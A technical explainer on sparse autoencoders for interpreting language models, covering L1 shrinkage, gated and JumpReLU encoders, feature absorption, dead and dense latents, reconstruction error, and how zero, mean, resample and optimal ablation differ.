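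Latents shrink in a classic sparse autoencoder because it is trained to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where x is an activation vector, x̂ its reconstruction and z the latents. The second term pulls the latents below the values that best reconstruct x.

Suppose that some direction is present in x with strength g on a share p of tokens and is absent from the rest, and that one latent has exactly this direction, with length 1. If the latent takes the value a whenever the direction is present, the average loss is

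p · [(g − a)² + λa]

The minimum is at a = g − λ/2, which is again the soft-thresholding result. It does not depend on p, because p multiplies both terms. In theory, the penalty therefore reduces every latent's activation by the same amount, however often the latent fires, and the weakest activations shrink by the largest proportion.

In early 2024, researchers tested this prediction on Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512 dimensions in its residual stream. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on each of the model's six layers, with a penalty that should have reduced every activation by about 0.5. The reconstructions were on average 11 to 16% shorter than the original vectors in the first five layers, and almost the same length in the last.

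The researchers then froze the encoders so that the same latents would fire on the same tokens. They retrained the decoders, along with a scale factor for each latent, without the penalty. Weakly active latents needed the largest factors, and the correlation between the factor and the logarithm of the latent's activation was −0.71. Some of this correlation is built in, because the factor is the corrected activation divided by the original one. The difference between the two activations had almost no correlation with activation strength (−0.08), as one would expect if the penalty subtracts a constant.

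Contrary to the prediction about frequency, latents that fired frequently needed larger corrections than rare ones, in both relative and absolute terms. The most affected latents were therefore those that fired often but weakly.

Replacing a layer's activations with their reconstructions raises the language model's perplexity. Correcting the scale and retraining the bias removed about 16% of that increase. Retraining the decoder's directions as well removed 24%.

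### Correcting each activation separately

A single scale factor corrects a latent by the same proportion on every input. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* used a more exact test, which researchers at OpenAI had proposed in 2024. The test corrects each activation separately without changing which latents are active.

The test used a synthetic model that compressed 32 known features into 8 dimensions. Each feature was zero on 95% of inputs. The trained model represented 22 of the features and dropped the other 10. The paper compared an L1 autoencoder with a TopK autoencoder on the model's activations. The TopK autoencoder has no penalty and keeps only the k largest latents. Both autoencoders had 128 latents, with about four active on each input.

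The test used 5,000 new activation vectors. For each vector, it kept the decoder and each autoencoder's set of active latents fixed, and adjusted only the values of those latents, never below zero, to minimise the squared error. If an autoencoder's values were already optimal for that set, the error would not fall.

| | L1 | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents per input | 4.23 | 4.00 |
| Reduction in squared error | 91.2% | 64.8% |
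| Average change in the active values | +22.5% | −0.05% |

The L1 autoencoder mostly activated latents that could reconstruct the input well, but their values were too low. In the paper's main comparison, its error before the correction was about a third higher than the TopK model's. If the reductions in the table apply to those errors, the L1 model's error would fall to roughly a third of the TopK model's, although the L1 model also had slightly more active latents.

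Individual TopK activations were also inaccurate, since correcting them removed nearly two thirds of the error. TopK did remove the bias, because the activations were too high about as much as they were too low, and the corrections cancelled out on average.

The figure of 22.5% belongs to one small synthetic model and one penalty strength. A stronger penalty or weaker features would make it larger.

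### Ranking latents by strength

If every latent lost exactly λ/2 whenever it fired, the order of the active latents on a single input would stay the same, but the order of their averages over many inputs could change. Suppose the penalty takes 0.5 from each activation, latent A has a true strength of 1 on 40% of tokens, and latent B has a true strength of 4 on 9% of tokens. Averaged over all tokens, A's true strength is higher than B's (0.40 versus 0.36), but its shrunken strength is lower (0.20 versus 0.315).

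| | True mean activation | Mean activation after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Latent B | 0.36 | 0.315 |

Latent A should rank above latent B but ends up below it, because A loses half of its value every time it fires and B loses only an eighth. Averaging only over the tokens on which each latent fires would avoid this reversal, but it would also ignore how often each latent fires.

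Even on one input, shrinkage can change the order of the latents' activations if their directions overlap. Suppose latents C and D each have a true strength of 1, and the cosine between their directions is 0.5. A third latent, E, has a true strength of 1.1 and is at right angles to both. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when C and D are each 0.67 and E is 0.6. C and D shrink less than E because each also reconstructs part of what the other has lost.

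Comparisons between autoencoders have the same problem, because a latent trained with a stronger penalty will look weaker even if it has the same direction and fires on the same text. Anyone ranking the latents of an L1 autoencoder by strength should therefore correct the activations for shrinkage first, as the refinement test does.

### Separating presence from strength

The encoder of a classic autoencoder decides whether a latent is active and also estimates how strongly. Sparsity requires a penalty only on the decision. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore split the encoder into two paths:

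gate = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

magnitude = ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

A latent's value is its magnitude if its gate is positive, and zero otherwise. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of the gate.

An on/off decision provides no gradient for training, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues added a third term to the loss. It trains the positive gate values to reconstruct x alone, through a copy of the decoder that this term cannot change. The gate values still shrink, but this no longer affects the reconstruction. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 2 might have a gate value of 1.5. That is enough to switch the latent on, and the magnitude path gives it a value close to 2. A feature of strength 0.4 would probably still have a gate value of zero. The gated design thus corrects the values of latents that fire but does not recover features so weak that the penalty keeps their latents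 off.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested gated autoencoders on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Google's Gemma-7B. On the one-layer model's neurons, the gated autoencoders' reconstructions had almost no bias in length, while the classic autoencoders' were too short, and the shortfall grew as λ rose. At many of the sites tested, gated autoencoders needed half as many active latents to reconstruct activations equally well. Human raters found the two kinds of latents about equally easy to interpret.

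Most of this improvement did not come from correcting the shrinkage. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a classic autoencoder's directions and retrained only the scale and offset of its magnitudes, the shrinkage disappeared, but reconstruction improved only slightly. They conclude that gated training also learns better directions. An L1 penalty can therefore distort the latents' directions as well as their magnitudes.

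To save parameters, the two paths share their weights except for a scale factor and a bias for each latent. With this sharing, the gated encoder is equivalent to a single layer with a different activation function, JumpReLU:

JumpReLU(u) = u if u > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here u is the latent's value before thresholding, and θ is the threshold, which differs between latents. JumpReLU autoencoders, which many of the same researchers introduced later in 2024, use this function directly. The table compares this function with soft-thresholding when both set values up to 0.5 to zero.

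| Value before the threshold | Soft-thresholding | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 |

Subtracting a known constant from a non-zero value loses no information, because an observer can add the constant back. Setting values to zero does lose information. Both functions set 0.1 and 0.4 to zero, so a weakly present feature looks the same as an absent one.

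JumpReLU also makes the meaning of a small activation depend on the latent's threshold. A latent with a threshold of 0.5 never takes a value between zero and 0.5, so 0.6 is close to its minimum nonzero value. The same activation could be unusually high for a latent with a threshold of 0.05. Comparing raw activations between latents therefore does not show how far each is above its own threshold.

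### Removing the lowest activations

Classic autoencoders tend to have many low activations, which are often difficult to interpret. In one autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a latent that responded strongly to apostrophes also responded weakly to many unrelated tokens. If 20 latents were active on a token, roughly the five strongest made sense and the rest became less and less clear. Low activations might therefore reflect noise that the autoencoder reproduces but the language model does not use.

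In 2024, researchers tested whether low activations represent only noise by setting every activation below a threshold to zero. They measured the squared error of the reconstruction and the language model's cross-entropy when it used the reconstruction in place of its own activations. If the low activations were only noise, removing them should have increased the squared error without affecting prediction.

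Halving the number of active latents raised cross-entropy by about 0.08, which corresponds to roughly 8% higher perplexity. Both reconstruction and prediction became worse, so the language model had used information in at least some of the discarded low activations. The result concerns these activations as a group and does not show which of them mattered.

The test probably overstates how much the model uses the variation in those values, because removing positive activations also shortens a reconstruction that shrinkage has already made too short. Replacing each removed value with a constant might have repaired part of the damage, as it did for the feed-forward activations described earlier, but the researchers did not try this. They also did not remove an equal number of randomly chosen active latents, which would have shown how much less the low activations matter than typical ones.

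One threshold for the whole autoencoder worked better than thresholds adapted to each latent's usual range. So in that autoencoder, a latent's absolute value was a better guide to which activations could be removed than its value relative to its typical level.

The researchers also tried training with a penalty on the square root of each activation, √z. The slope of this penalty is 1/(2√z), whereas the slope of the L1 penalty is constant, so the new penalty discourages weak activations more and shrinks strong ones less. The median activation rose from 0.28 to 0.43, and the lengths of the reconstructions became more accurate. The square-root penalty gave better results than L1 for a given number of active latents, except when about 15 or fewer were active per token.

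Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that removing low activations from a trained classic autoencoder might close some of the gap with gated autoencoders, because it imitates the threshold that gated ones use. The test on Pythia-70M supports the idea that many low activations contribute less than one would expect from their number.

### Activation as a share of capacity

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, argue that a latent's average activation measures how much of the network's capacity it takes up. They wanted to measure superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For each latent in an L1 autoencoder, they calculate its share of all activation:

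p_i = (total activation of latent i) / (total activation of all latents)

They then convert the shares into an effective number of features, F:

F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

F is 100 if 100 latents have equal shares of the activation, and close to 1 if one latent has nearly all of it. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

They defend this use of magnitude by pointing to the L1 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for each unit of activation. A latent can have a large activation only if it reduces the reconstruction error enough to offset the penalty. On this argument, magnitude has a meaning that it lacks in an ordinary neuron, whose scale can be arbitrary.

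However, their derivation leaves out the shrinkage. It states that the best value of an active latent is c_i/λ, where c_i measures how well the latent's direction matches the part of the input that the other latents leave unexplained. For a direction of length 1, setting the slope of the loss to zero actually gives

z_i = c_i − λ/2

With c_i = 2 and λ = 0.1, their formula, c_i/λ, gives 20, while the correct one, c_i − λ/2, gives 1.95. The error matters because dividing every value by λ would leave the shares unchanged, whereas subtracting λ/2 lowers the shares of weak latents.

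Suppose 2 latents have a true strength of 2, 20 latents have a true strength of 0.25, and all fire equally often. The weak latents then account for 56% of the total activation, and the effective number of features is about 14. If the penalty reduces each activation by 0.2, each weak latent drops to 0.05 and together they account for only 22% of the total. The effective number of features falls to about 5.6, even though the network has not changed and all 22 latents still fire on the same inputs.

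Bereska and colleagues validated the measure on 100 synthetic models that each compress 20 features into 5 neurons. Values calculated from autoencoder activations correlated at 0.94 with values calculated directly from the models' weights. This is good evidence that the measure can rank such models correctly. But correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it would remain high even if shrinkage lowered every estimate by the same proportion.

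They recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings rather than to count features. This avoids some of the problem, but the same λ does not guarantee the same shrinkage. If one network's activations are half as large as another's, the same λ shrinks them by twice the proportion. A difference in the effective number of features could then reflect the scale of the activations. To test for this, one could correct the magnitudes before calculating the shares, or repeat the comparison at several values of λ.

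A latent's share of total activation also differs from its share of information. A constant latent carries no information but can have a large share of activation, while a rare but informative latent can have a tiny one. Bereska and colleagues intend rare and weak features to count for less, and they note that their assumption linking magnitude to importance can fail.

### Massive activations and reproducible latents

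Without a penalty on magnitude, training can have difficulty settling on one set of latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces one such problem to massive activations, which are extremely large values that many language models produce in a few dimensions at a few token positions. As a result, 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models studied lay along a single direction.

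When one direction accounts for nearly all the variance in a model's activations, an autoencoder can look far more accurate than it is. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, TopK autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Nearly everything that distinguishes one ordinary passage from another could therefore be in a part of the activations that hardly affects the total variance.

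Massive activations also affect which latents seem important. Delisle and Tan trained TopK autoencoders several times on the same activations, from different random initial weights. They measured each latent's importance by how much zeroing it raised the language model's cross-entropy, and counted a latent as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a latent from another run. In GPT-2, about 47% of all latents were shared, but only about 3 of the 50 most important were.

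Many combinations of latents can reconstruct the main direction equally well. A single latent pointing exactly along it can reconstruct a signal of size a with an activation of a. Two latents that each lean 60 degrees away from it, on opposite sides, also work because their sideways parts cancel, and each needs an activation of a. TopK training only limits the number of active latents, so it can settle on either solution.

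Zeroing one member of the pair destroys the cancellation and leaves a squared error of a², as much as zeroing both. Three quarters of that error lies outside the main direction. Delisle and Tan found signs of the same effect in real models. In GPT-2, zeroing only the sideways parts of the top 50 latents, one latent at a time, did 97.5% as much damage as zeroing them completely. These latents mattered to the reconstruction partly because of how the autoencoder had divided up the signal.

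An L1 penalty makes the solutions unequal because it is proportional to a for the single latent and to 2a for the pair. Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to the TopK loss for GPT-2, trained five autoencoders at each penalty strength and compared every pair of runs.

| Strength of the penalty | Top 50 latents shared | All latents shared | Active latents per token | Variance outside the main direction left unexplained |
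|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 45.8% | 64.0 | 13.9% |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 47.9% | 64.0 | 13.9% |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 51.2% | 63.8 | 13.9% |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 57.3% | 63.5 | 13.9% |

At these strengths, the penalty made the important latents reproducible and barely worsened reconstruction. In Pythia-1.4B, however, the strongest penalty tested cut the number of active latents from 64 to about 8 and raised the unexplained variance outside the main direction from 23% to 54%.

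The two-solution example does not fully explain the improvement. At the highest strength for GPT-2, latents that partly aligned with the main direction still made up 73% of the top 50, and the autoencoders had many more of them than before. Different runs now tended to find the same partly aligned latents, rather than replacing them with a single aligned one.

Gated autoencoders, which leave magnitudes unpenalised to avoid shrinkage, had the same instability in GPT-2. Adding a penalty on their magnitudes raised sharing among the top 50 latents from 11% to 98%. With a weaker penalty, sharing was 89% when the penalty's gradient reached only the magnitude-specific parameters, but 10% when it reached only the shared encoder. Penalising magnitudes, which causes shrinkage, therefore also made the important latents consistent.

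Delisle and Tan also got this benefit without an L1 or other activation penalty, by removing the main direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the models with the problem, this raised sharing among the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The reconstruction still included the massive activations that the language model depends on, but the autoencoder's latents had to account only for the rest.

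## Silent latents and reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders

On any one token, nearly all the latents of a sparse autoencoder are zero. A concept can be present in the language model's activations while its latent is zero, so a zero does not reliably show that the concept does not apply to the text at that point. The dictionary may also have no latent for the concept, in which case the information ends up in the reconstruction error.

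### Feature absorption

Language models' activations encode the first letter of the current word. In 2024, researchers found autoencoder latents that fire on most words beginning with S but stay silent on a few, where a latent for the particular word fires instead. This is called feature absorption, and *Sparse but Wrong* describes it as a way for an autoencoder to become sparser by mixing features that form a hierarchy.

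The hierarchy here is that every "short" is also a word beginning with S. Suppose that the model represents "begins with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a direction t, at right angles to each other and both of length 1. A rarer word with no latent of its own, such as "sextant", produces the activation s, while "short" produces s + t. Ignoring shrinkage, two different dictionaries can reconstruct both words perfectly:

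| | Active on "sextant" | Active on "short" | L1 penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | "Begins with S" at 1 | "Begins with S" at 1, "short" at 1 | 2λ |
| Absorption | "Begins with S" at 1 | "Short" at 1.41 | 1.41λ |

With absorption, the "short" latent points along s + t, so it includes the first letter. This uses one fewer active latent and cuts the penalty by 29% without adding any error, so training favours it. A one-layer encoder can easily silence the "begins with S" latent on "short". With encoder weights s − t, the latent's value is 1 on "sextant" and 0 on "short". A TopK autoencoder has no penalty to reduce, but absorption frees one of its k places for another latent.

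The activation for "short" therefore still contains information about the first letter, even though the "begins with S" latent is zero. An observer can decode the letter from the "short" latent, and the language model can use it. Someone who used the "begins with S" latent as a detector would miss exactly those words that are common enough to have their own latents. More training would not help, because absorption lowers the loss. A larger dictionary could make the problem worse, since it has room for more single-word latents.

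### Limits on the number of active latents

Researchers choose the average number of active latents per token, called L0, when they train an autoencoder. They usually present this choice as a trade-off, since a lower L0 means sparser latents but less accurate reconstruction. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that some values are incorrect, because too low an L0 also changes what the latents represent.

The paper's first test used five synthetic features, each present on 40% of inputs, so an average input contained two. The fifth feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. Another had an L0 of 1.8, which was possible because the limit applied to the average over a batch. It started from the correct solution but moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each took on a component of the fifth. When the fifth feature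 instead tended to be absent when the others were present, their latents took on a negative component of it.

Mixing of this kind lowers the error. Suppose that feature B, of strength 1, is present on 80% of the inputs that contain feature A, but the limit prevents B's latent from firing when A's does. The mean squared error is 0.8 if A's latent points only along A, but 0.16 if it points along A + 0.8B. B's latent is zero on many inputs that contain B, while the mixed latent adds some of B to the reconstruction whenever it fires, even when B is absent.

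In a larger test, an average of 11 of the 50 features were present. An autoencoder with an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Selecting for low reconstruction error would therefore have favoured the incorrect dictionary. Every latent was wrong to some degree when L0 was too low, but many were still correct when it was too high.

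The true features of a language model are unknown, so the paper estimates the right L0 from the decoder. If each latent represents one concept, most latent directions should have almost no overlap with a randomly chosen activation. In autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. On a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, probes that used only a few latents also did best near that value. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

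The estimate is approximate. For one layer of Gemma, the overlap was lowest at a higher L0, and the paper suggests that a single L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others. The probing results also measure what information can be decoded, so they don't show that an autoencoder with an L0 of 200 has latents that match what the model uses.

### Starved latents

A dead latent is inactive on all or nearly all inputs, and like a dead feed-forward neuron, it gets no gradient to its encoder weights. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) traces the problem to the geometry of the L1 penalty.

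For a fixed dictionary, finding the best latent values under an L1 penalty is a lasso problem. As with correlated predictors in regression, the solution is unstable when directions in the dictionary are similar, and a small change in the input can move the activation from one latent to another. Chaudhry and colleagues describe the sensitivity of the solution with a quantity that grows in proportion to

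‖D_offᵀ D_on‖ / λ_min(D_onᵀ D_on)

where D_on contains the directions of the active latents and D_off those of the inactive ones. The numerator measures how much the two groups overlap. The denominator is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of overlaps among the active directions, which approaches zero when some of them are nearly redundant. For two active directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5, it is 0.5, and with a cosine of 0.99 it is 0.01, which makes the solution 50 times as sensitive. An encoder with one linear layer and a ReLU cannot follow such abrupt changes, and Chaudhry and colleagues argue that some latents end up permanently silent as a result.

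Their remedy combines two methods from regression, the adaptive lasso and the elastic net:

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ Σ w_i |z_i| + λ₂ Σ z_i²

The squared term makes the solution change smoothly with the input. The weight w_i depends on the latent's average activation during training:

w_i = (average activation of the most active latents / average activation of latent i)^0.5

with limits of 0.01 and 10. A latent whose average is a hundredth of the reference value has a weight of 10, while one with four times the reference value has a weight of 0.5. This reduces shrinkage for latents that are active often and strongly, but it also penalises quiet latents more, which could kill them. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore start with equal weights and phase in the others later. When they used the adaptive weights without the squared term, training often collapsed, so the squared term probably does most of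 the work of keeping latents alive.

They compared this method with TopK autoencoders of the same size. Explained variance is the share of variance in the model's activations that the autoencoder reconstructs.

| Model | Target L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, adaptive elastic net | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, adaptive elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
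| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 90.4% | 85.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 58.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 65.6% | 46.9% |

The remedy kept more latents alive in every case but one, but its reconstructions were always less accurate. The TopK autoencoders lacked the extra loss terms that researchers normally use to revive dead latents, so the comparison overstates the remedy's advantage over standard practice in keeping latents alive. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute some of the remaining dead latents on Llama to limited data. They trained a dictionary of about 131,000 latents on about 400 million tokens, so a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would appear about four times.

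### Latents that are dead from the start

In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found that many latents are dead before training begins. Autoencoders with the same settings had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. In AlphaFold3, a few activation dimensions have large values that hardly change between inputs.

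These dimensions shift each latent by a constant. If μ is the mean activation and w_i the latent's encoder weights, the pre-activation at the start of training is

w_i · x = w_i · μ + w_i · (x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input, and only the second varies. Suppose that one dimension is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A weight of +0.01 on the large dimension adds about 10 to the pre-activation, so the latent fires on every input, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so the latent never fires. Since the starting weights are random, which latents fire depends on chance rather than on the concepts in the data.

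Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by γ, the length of the mean activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. They derive the share of latents whose pre-activation is negative on every one of N inputs:

Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. The formula gives almost no dead latents at γ = 1, about 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15, and it approaches 50% for larger values. A TopK autoencoder has more dead latents at the start, because latents with positive pre-activations also fail to fire if k others are always larger. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents that were always negative, and of 0.89 with the share that were dead in a TopK autoencoder.

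Some of these latents recover. In tests on synthetic data, those that were inactive only because other latents outranked them revived within about 200,000 training steps, as the higher-ranked activations shrank. Latents with permanently negative pre-activations recovered only as the autoencoder's bias learned the mean, and these latents stayed dead when Simon and colleagues froze the bias. At γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90% of latents were still dead after two million steps.

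Starting the bias at the centre of the activations removes the shift. In a layer of ESM3, another protein model, this cut the share of latents that were dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero. With centring, an autoencoder with 2,048 latents matched 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while one with 8,192 latents and no centring matched 73. The dead latents in ESM3 were therefore a sign that the dictionary lacked concepts that the activations contained.

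Even with centring, 58% of the latents for Evo1, a model of DNA, were still dead after training. Only 4 of the model's 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance, so latents that point in other directions are always outcompeted for activation. Rescaling the components to equal variance removed the dead latents. They had been silent because their directions had a low share of the variance, so their silence was not evidence that they had nothing to represent.

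Chaudhry and colleagues attribute dead latents to a penalty that makes training unstable, while Simon and colleagues attribute them to the geometry of the activations, which silences many latents before training begins. The evidence is also mixed on whether dead latents make the dictionary lose information. Centring reduced the number of dead latents and recovered more known concepts. The adaptive elastic net revived latents on Llama without improving the reconstruction, so that result does not show that the dead latents should have represented something important. Similarly, Cetin and colleagues revived dead feed-forward neurons with noise, but this did not lower their model's training loss.

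Outliers are also unlikely to be a general explanation for dead latents in language models. Simon and colleagues tried several learning rates and were able to train autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tested. The 80 to 88% of latents that were dead in the TopK autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B must therefore depend partly on other choices, such as the much larger dictionary or the fixed learning rate. Whatever the cause, a dead latent does not show whether the language model represents a given concept.

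### Rare latents and their effects

A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 can have a large effect when it fires, even though it looks almost dead. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) compared firing frequency with causal effect in 20 autoencoders. They scored each latent by attribution patching, which multiplies its activation by the gradient of the change in the model's output. They averaged the absolute result over inputs and counted a latent as causal if its score exceeded a threshold.

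The rank correlation between how often a latent was active and whether it was causal was negative in three of the four kinds of autoencoder. It ranged from −0.70 to −0.10 in gated, standard ReLU and p-anneal autoencoders, so rarer latents were more likely to be causal in these three. P-anneal autoencoders use a penalty that starts as L1 and gradually becomes more like a count of active latents. In TopK autoencoders the correlation was +0.74.

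Sarkar and Deka attribute the exception to the TopK rule. A latent fires only if it is among the k largest, so latents that fire often also tend to have large average activations, and attribution patching gives higher scores to larger activations. Sarkar and Deka explain the negative correlations in less detail. Shrinkage might contribute, since many latents in the L1 autoencoders on Pythia-70M described earlier fired often but weakly, and these would get low scores.

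The negative correlations are striking because the score is an average, so a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens needs 100 times the effect per firing to match one that fires on 10%. But they do not establish a general rule. Over all 20 autoencoders the correlation was +0.24, and Sarkar and Deka's preregistered hypothesis of a correlation above 0.70 failed.

The scores are also only estimates of causal effect. On 1,000 latents from a Gemma-2-2B autoencoder, they had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the results of exchanging activations between inputs. The correlation was 0.36 when Sarkar and Deka set latents to zero instead, and 0.19, not clearly different from zero, when they replaced each latent with its average.

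Whether a latent appears causal also depends on the text. Earlier researchers identified 56 latents in an autoencoder for Pythia-70M that help the model match verbs with their subjects. On sentences that test this skill, 55 of the 56 were among the 5% of latents with the highest scores, but on general web text the method found only about 4% of them. An average over general text can therefore miss latents that matter for a particular task.

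### Very frequent latents

Sparse autoencoders often contain some latents that are active on 10 to 50% of tokens. Their activations are hard to interpret, and some researchers have treated these latents as artefacts of training and added penalties to remove them.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these dense latents come from the autoencoder or from the language model. They took an autoencoder for a late layer of Gemma-2-2B, removed from the model's activations every direction that its dense latents spanned, and trained a new autoencoder on what remained, which learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of less frequent latents, dense latents appeared as before. Longer training did not reduce their number, so something in the model's activations causes them.

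Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Latents cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is −3, the latent for the positive direction is zero and its partner is 3. The first latent is then zero because the quantity has the opposite sign, not because it is absent.

Sun and colleagues found that some dense latents track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in". In one late layer, 21 dense latents each raise or lower the probability of many words that start with the same letter. A model might need these signals on nearly every token, so there is little reason to expect them to be sparse.

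The position and word-class latents correlate with properties of the text, which shows that this information can be decoded from them but not that the model uses it. There is causal evidence that the model uses a pair of latents linked to its confidence. Ablating the pair lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, concentrating probability on fewer words. The effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues held fixed the scale factor in the model's final normalisation step, which suggests that the model adjusts its confidence through that step.

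Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The retraining experiment does not rule this out, because removing the directions would also remove the features in those mixtures.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the part of an activation that the latents don't capture. If it were random noise, replacing the activation with its reconstruction should affect the language model about as much as adding random noise of the same size.

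In 2024, a researcher compared sparse autoencoder reconstructions in GPT-2 with random vectors at the same distance from the original activations, using two million tokens of text. At every layer of the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the next-word probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, as measured by KL divergence. Shrinkage did not explain the gap, which remained above a factor of two when only one token's activation was replaced. For the outputs of the attention layers, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7.

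*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that two follow-up studies found that the gap disappears when the baseline is instead a random error pointing along the difference between two randomly chosen activations.

This could happen if, for example, a layer has 100 dimensions but its activations vary along only 10 of them and later layers respond only to those 10. On average, a tenth of a random error's squared length would lie in those 10 dimensions, while the difference between two real activations would lie entirely within them. An autoencoder's error would mostly lie there too, since there is little to reconstruct elsewhere. The error therefore changes the model's output about as much as an equally large difference between two real activations does, and the larger effect of the reconstruction is not a sign that autoencoders make unusually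 harmful mistakes.

Engels and colleagues also tested how systematic the error is, using TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a linear map from the original activation to the error on 150,000 tokens and tested it on 97,000 others. The map typically predicted about half of the variance in the error, ranging from 15 to 72% across autoencoders. A similar map predicted 70 to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. The autoencoders thus left out much the same directions each time. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, so the map was not just correcting for shrinkage.

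When Engels and colleagues added either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the error back to the reconstruction, the language model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Information missing from every latent can therefore still affect the model's output.

Larger dictionaries might recover some but not all of this information. In the middle layers of Gemma, the predictable part of the error shrank as the number of latents grew, while the unpredictable part stayed about the same at a fixed L0. New autoencoders trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and their latents were harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues suggest that the unpredictable part contains fewer features that an autoencoder could still learn, and that some of it may consist of nonlinear combinations of features,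 which adding latents would never capture. Finding better latent values for the same dictionary lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly reduced the unpredictable part.

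## How ablation treats small units

In many of the experiments described so far, researchers assessed units by setting their values to zero and measuring how much worse the network performed. Later layers process a zero like any other value, not as a sign that the unit is absent. If a unit's value is normally far from zero, those layers may never receive a zero from it except during ablation. The result of an ablation therefore depends on the replacement value as well as on the unit.

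### Four replacement values

Let h(x) be a unit's value on input x, M(x) the network's normal output, and M(x, a) the network's output when a researcher sets the unit's value to a. Four common kinds of ablation differ only in the value chosen for a.

| Ablation | Output | Replacement value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | M(x, 0) | Zero |
| Mean | M(x, E[h]) | The unit's average over a dataset |
| Resample | M(x, h(x′)) | The unit's value on another input x′, drawn at random |
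| Optimal | M(x, a*) | The constant that does the least damage |

The damage is the loss gap:

Δ = E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

where E is the average over inputs and L measures the difference between two outputs, for example by KL divergence. The optimal constant a* is the value of a that makes Δ smallest.

Suppose two units each have an outgoing weight of 2 and feed straight into the output. The first always equals 3. Zeroing it shifts the output by 6 on every input, although a constant carries no information about the input. Mean ablation replaces the unit's value with its average, which is also 3, so it correctly shows no effect. The second unit is 0 on 99 inputs in 100 and 4 on the other, so its value identifies the rare input exactly. Zeroing it shifts the output by 8 on that input, but by only 0.08 on average. Ranking the units by the average effect of zeroing them would put the constant unit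 above the informative one, with a score 75 times as large.

Zero ablation thus measures how far a researcher moves a unit, which need not match how much information the unit provides. If L is the squared difference between outputs, and the unit has mean μ, standard deviation σ and outgoing weight w, the loss gaps are:

- zero ablation: w²(μ² + σ²)
- mean ablation: w²σ²
- resample ablation: 2w²σ²

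Only zero ablation depends on the mean. Resampling doubles the result of mean ablation because the original value and its replacement both vary. In this simple case the optimal constant is the mean, so optimal and mean ablation agree. For the two units, the formulas give:

| Ablation | Unit that always equals 3 | Unit that is usually 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 36 | 0.64 |
| Mean or optimal | 0 | 0.63 |
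| Resample | 0 | 1.27 |

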